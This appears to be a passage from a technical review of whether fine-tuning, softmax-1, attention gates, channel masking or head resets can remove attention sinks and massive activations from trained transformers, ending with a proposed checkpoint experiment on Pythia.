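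*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks that look alike can also do different jobs in image models. Some sinks have very short value vectors and let a head do nothing. Others have value vectors of normal length and send the same information to many tokens. Replacing the value vector with zero had little effect for the first kind but changed the model's internal representations for the second.

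Adding gates removed the do-nothing sinks that Fesser and colleagues could detect but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information. Someone who only counted sinks could mistake the new sinks for the do-nothing sinks returning.

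## Can later fine-tuning undo the reliance?

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves attention sinks and massive activations almost unchanged. Attempts to remove them from a trained model have shrunk them or made the model depend on them less, often with little harm to performance. But the same methods work much better when used from the start of training.

Later training could leave an attention sink or outlier dimension as it was, move it to another token, head or channel, shrink it while the model performs as well as before, or remove it while performance falls. These outcomes describe the structure's presence, so whether the model relies on it has to be tested separately.

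### Instruction tuning

Developers turn a pre-trained model into a chat model largely through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers. Gu and colleagues compared the sink rates of four base models with those of their chat versions:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
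| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Only Mistral's count changed much, falling by about 94 of its 1,024 heads. These heads may have dropped just below the 0.3 threshold, or they may use a different token as their sink, which the sink rate would miss. Mistral's sink does move easily. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that its massive activation sits at the first full stop when BOS is missing and at the first position when BOS is present.

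*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same stability for activations. Instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral have outliers in the same channels as the base models, with nearly the same size. The paper concludes that outliers originate in the transformer architecture, but their persistence doesn't show this. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already produce the outliers, so it could preserve them even if they were an accident of early training.

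Reliance also survives instruction tuning. Oh and colleagues traced the massive activation to "massive weights", a few rows of W_gate and W_up in one early feed-forward block. In Llama-3-8B, the top five rows of each matrix together contain 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. Zeroing them cut the base model's average accuracy on five tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%. When the same rows were zeroed in the instruction-tuned version, it responded to an example request by repeating it.

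### Switching to softmax-1 late in training

Softmax-1 nearly eliminates sinks when a network trains with it from the start. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a later switch to softmax-1 in *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*. They used DNABERT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that learns by filling in masked pieces of DNA sequences, and trained each version for 200,000 steps. They then fine-tuned the models to classify DNA and quantized weights and activations to 6 bits. A score of 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

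| Steps with softmax-1 | Score | Score after quantization | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 20.7 | 65% |
| Last 20,000 | 59.2 | 27.6 | 53% |
| Last 40,000 | 59.3 | 28.3 | 52% |
| Last 100,000 | 60.6 | 30.4 | 50% |
| All 200,000 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 5% |

Switching to softmax-1 late in training did not hurt performance, but even switching halfway through gave only a small part of the benefit. In the model that used softmax-1 for just the last 40,000 steps, the largest activation fell from 61.6 to 28.5, but average kurtosis fell only from 271 to 251. With softmax-1 throughout training, they were 10.6 and 21.

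The halfway model had only half as many steps with softmax-1 as the model that used it throughout. Training another model from scratch with softmax-1 for 100,000 steps would separate the effect of the early softmax training from that of the shorter exposure. Late switching looks much better in Luo and colleagues' 8-bit results, with losses of 3% to 8%. But some of those scores match the fine-tuning scores in another table to two decimal places, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

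The result also depends on model size and quantization method. Luo and colleagues quantized a DNA model with 2.5 billion parameters to 4 bits. With SmoothQuant, which compensates for outliers, performance fell by 15% after a late switch to softmax-1, 16% with softmax-1 from the start and 38% without softmax-1. With plain quantization, it fell by 82%, 26% and 98%, respectively.

Later fine-tuning can also bring large activations back. In the small model with the 40,000-step switch, the largest activation was 28.5 after fine-tuning all the weights but 140.9 after fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

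*FROST* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the softmax in an already trained model, Phi-4-Reasoning, with softmax-1 and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on mathematics problems. Average kurtosis fell from 242 to 22, compared with 189 after the same fine-tuning with ordinary softmax. The largest activation fell only from 35.3 to 29.7. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so shrinking one value by 16% would only halve its contribution. Most of the drop in kurtosis must therefore have come from changes in other activations.

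In *FROST*, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 51.7% with softmax-1 and 42.3% with ordinary softmax. This comparison is hard to interpret because the original model solved only 2 of 30 competition problems, and its answers were about 1,000 tokens long, which is very short for a model designed for long reasoning. The paper doesn't report whether the sinks weakened.

The paper's proof also wrongly assumes that adding the same constant to every score leaves softmax-1 unchanged, as it does with ordinary softmax.

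A constant added to all of a head's scores also changes how a late switch, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator, affects that head. Suppose a head scores BOS at 5 and two other tokens at 0. The denominator is about 150, so adding 1 shrinks the weights by less than 1%. If the scores are 0, −5 and −5, ordinary softmax gives the same weights, but the denominator is about 1.01, so adding 1 roughly halves them. A late switch may therefore do little to make some heads change. None of these studies measured how common such heads are.

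### Adding gates to a finished model

Bondarenko and colleagues added gates to the attention heads of a trained OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. A new gate would normally start half open and halve its head's output, so they doubled the gate's value to leave the model almost unchanged at first. They also added a small penalty on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, then trained the model for 4,000 steps, or about 0.5 billion tokens, well under 1% of its pre-training.

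| Fine-tuning | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 2,086 | 29.5 |
| With gates and penalty | 50.9 | 665 | 29.2 |

The outliers shrank and performance held up, but kurtosis fell by only about two-thirds, compared with about 97% or more in the 125-million-parameter OPT models that had gates from the start. The models differ in size, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the penalty.

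Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) later got a worse result when they added gates to two Qwen3 models during fine-tuning, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They compared this with their own method, WeMask, which sets part of the first token's vector to zero before it enters attention. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.4% | 40.3% |
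| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning with gates | 69.8% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning with WeMask | 73.7% | 78.5% |
| WeMask added after ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning is a more useful baseline here than the model before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B initially scored 18% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives about 25%. It evidently failed to answer in the expected format, and much of the later gain probably came from learning that format.

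The gates lowered performance by about 3 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. Shi and colleagues suggest that adding gates during fine-tuning disrupts what the model has already learned. They don't report sink rates for the gated models, so the sinks may have remained. They also don't say how they initialized the gates. If the gates started half open, fine-tuning first had to compensate for halving every head's output. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues found that gates present from the start kept sinks from forming through 3.5 trillion tokens of training.

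### Hiding the first token's vector

In every layer after the massive activation appears, WeMask hides the channels with the largest normalization gains. Shi and colleagues found that hiding up to 70% of channels this way, without retraining, changed Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by less than half a point. But the massive channels tend to have small gains, so WeMask probably doesn't hide them. When they instead hid the channels with the largest activations, accuracy on one test fell from 86.7% to 29.1%.

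Hiding all the channels is a better test because it necessarily includes the massive ones. Doing so lowered average accuracy on a slightly different set of five benchmarks from 64.4% to 37.9%. Fine-tuning with all the channels hidden raised accuracy to 62.2%, recovering 92% of the loss.

This full mask has almost the same effect as softmax-1. Qwen3 computes keys and values without biases, so a zero vector gives the first token a zero key and a zero value. The token's attention score is then always 0, so it adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output. Attention heads in the later layers can no longer use the massive activation, but they can still use the first token as an attention sink.

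The experiment shows that a trained network can largely adapt to losing the content of its sink token. The sink itself may remain, because heads could still send most of their attention to the first position. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether they do so under the full mask.

The full mask did more damage in mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K was 14.6%, compared with 20.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result probably overstates the damage, because Shi and colleagues trained the model with the mask in all the later layers but applied it in only one layer for the mathematics tests. The model was therefore tested with a massive activation that it had learned to do without.

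### Training with unreliable massive weights

Oh and colleagues tried to reduce reliance directly while keeping the massive weights. During 579 steps of fine-tuning, they set random entries in the top five massive rows to zero. The probability p of zeroing an entry at step t, out of T steps, was

p = 0.8 · (1 − t/T)

They restored the weights after every step, so the finished model still had all of them. They used this method, called MacDrop, with both LoRA and DoRA, a variant that learns the length of each weight vector separately from its direction. They then zeroed the top three massive rows and measured average accuracy on five tasks:

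| Model and method | Ordinary fine-tuning | With MacDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

With the massive weights intact, the Llama model trained with DoRA scored 76.1% without MacDrop and 76.4% with it. Removing those weights lowered the score by 36 points without MacDrop and by 4 points with it. This is strong evidence that brief fine-tuning can nearly end a network's reliance on particular weights.

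But the network may still rely on the massive activation itself. When the original weights keep being zeroed, the added matrices can compensate simply by producing the same activation. DoRA could make this easier, because if it still applies the learned length after the original row is zeroed, it would scale even a small correction up to full size. This might explain why DoRA did so much better than LoRA. Checking whether the massive activation remained after the weights were zeroed would settle the question, but Oh and colleagues did not report this.

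### Resetting sink heads

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, made the most drastic change, giving sink heads new random weights. The work uses BLOOM-1b7, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters and 384 heads. Schallon classes a head as collapsed if the first token gets more than half of its attention. The repair has four steps:

1. Replace the head's query, key and value weights with random ones.
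2. Set its output weights to zero, so that it adds nothing at first.
3. Freeze the rest of the network.
4. Train only the reset heads.

Schallon reset 108 heads in a first round and 39 in a second. The number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 341 after the first round and to 379 after the second. None of the collapsed heads recovered when they were trained for 15 epochs (passes through the training text) without being reset.

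The effect on performance depended on the text. Repair with data from C4, a collection of web text, lowered the model's perplexity on C4 from 32.4 to 29.3 (lower is better), while repair with Schallon's own collection of texts raised it to 74.1. On 12 short test passages, both repaired models had a perplexity of about 29, compared with 21.5 for the original. Schallon attributes this to specialization in the training texts. Extra training on C4 could also have improved predictions there without repairing any heads, and Schallon doesn't report the perplexity of the model trained without resets.

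The high recovery count is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears, because a head with random weights has no particular reason to favour the first token and so may count as healthy before it has learned anything useful. Schallon's training was also too short to rule out a slow return of the sinks. The C4 version was trained on about 1.6 million tokens over three epochs, whereas sinks took 1 to 2 billion tokens to appear in Gu and colleagues' models. They might return sooner in BLOOM, where the rest of the network already marks the first token.

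After the first pass, two healthy last-layer heads that Schallon had not reset became sinks. This fits Ran-Milo's prediction that suppressed sinks may re-form elsewhere, but two heads are very little evidence, and Schallon's second pass removed these sinks too.

BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The paper's own table shows that the heads that originally collapsed mostly have gentle distance penalties, so Schallon is wrong to explain the collapse by saying they have the steepest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 in head 0 and only 0.39 in head 15, and the collapsed heads are mostly those numbered 9 to 15. More likely, heads with steep penalties can't attend to the first token from far away, so only heads with gentle penalties can use it as a sink.

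### The outcomes compared

| Later change | Structure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, four models | Untouched, except for fewer first-token sinks in Mistral | Not compared |
| Softmax-1 for the last 10–50% of training, DNA model | Outliers shrink, but much less than with softmax-1 from the start | Kept |
| Softmax-1 during LoRA, Phi-4-Reasoning | Kurtosis shrinks, largest activation barely does | Higher than with ordinary fine-tuning |
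| Gates and penalty for 4,000 steps, OPT | Outliers shrink | Kept |
| Gates during fine-tuning, Qwen3 | Not measured | Falls by 3 to 6 points |
| First token's vector fully hidden, Qwen3-4B | Attention loses access to the massive activation | Falls by 2 points |
| MacDrop for 579 steps, Llama and Mistral | Massive weights untouched, reliance on them falls | Kept |
| Heads reset and briefly trained, BLOOM | Most sinks go, two appear elsewhere | Better on text like the training data, worse on other text |

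No attempt clearly removed a structure completely while keeping performance on all kinds of text. But nearly all used very little training, and only the DNA study used a sizeable share of a full training run.

### Why is undoing harder than preventing?

One reason is that the rest of the network has adapted to the structure. A network trained with gates or softmax-1 from the start can develop around them, but one that is already trained first has to replace what it has learned. In the full-mask experiment on Qwen3-4B, a fairly direct test of this explanation, hiding the first token's vector was very damaging at first, but fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. Adaptation therefore explains why removal is initially damaging, but it doesn't make the damage irreversible.

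Small learning rates may also slow the change. Bondarenko, Shi and the *FROST* team fine-tuned at rates of 0.00001 or 0.00002, 20 to 40 times lower than the peak rate in Gu and colleagues' pre-training. An AdamW step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so even if every step had moved it in the same direction, Bondarenko's fine-tuning could have changed a weight by only about 0.02, compared with about 4 in Gu's pre-training.

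A movement of 0.02 could still matter. When Bondarenko and colleagues trained a smaller OPT model from scratch, its weights started with a standard deviation of only 0.006. A low learning rate therefore doesn't rule out a large change. None of these studies tested the effect of the learning rate by repeating a late intervention at several rates.

Ordinary training also puts little pressure on the network to remove a sink, because a strong sink weakens the gradients that could undo it and models without sinks predict text only slightly better. In the closest test of this, Schallon's run without resets, no head recovered.

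Schallon concludes that these heads are in a sharp local minimum that gradient descent can't escape, but the run is too short to show that. If its epochs were as long as in Schallon's later experiments, it had only about 2,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The run shows that sink heads don't recover quickly, but more steps or a higher learning rate might change them.

### The missing experiment

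The DNA study comes closest to showing when the structures become hard to undo, but its models that switched later had less training left. A better experiment would make the same change at successive checkpoints of one run and then give every copy the same amount of further training.

Pythia-410m would be a good choice, because its sinks and massive activations appear at around step 1,000 and its three main massive channels settle by about step 4,000. The experimenter could start from steps 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, and make three copies of each checkpoint:

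- In the first copy, every head's key and value for the first token stay fixed at zero.
- In the second, the same is true of an ordinary token, to measure the normal cost of losing one token.
- The third copy continues unchanged.

All the copies would train on the same batches at the same constant learning rate. With the usual declining schedule, late checkpoints would recover slowly because the learning rate would be too low to change their weights much. Repeating part of the experiment at a second learning rate would test how much the results depend on that choice.

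The immediate rise in loss would measure how much the network relies on its first token at each checkpoint. The number of training tokens the altered copy needs to catch up with the unchanged one would measure how much retraining recovery takes. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the same gap in loss represents more training at a later checkpoint. The experimenter should therefore also record how many tokens earlier the unchanged copy had reached the altered copy's loss.

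Plotting both measures against the starting checkpoint would distinguish reliance from irreversibility. If the immediate damage grows during training but recovery still takes little fine-tuning, the network relies on the structure but can learn to work without it. If the fine-tuning needed for recovery jumps at around step 4,000, there may be a critical period. The comparison also needs a model trained with the zeros from the start. If that model performs well but the copies started from late checkpoints never catch up, their earlier training has made the change harder.

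After recovery, the experimenter should restore the original key and value calculation and measure the sinks again. If the old sink returned immediately, the network would have learned to work without it while keeping the mechanism that produces it. The experiment would also need several random seeds. At 5 billion training tokens per copy, the 21 copies from one seed would take 105 billion tokens, about a third of a full Pythia run.
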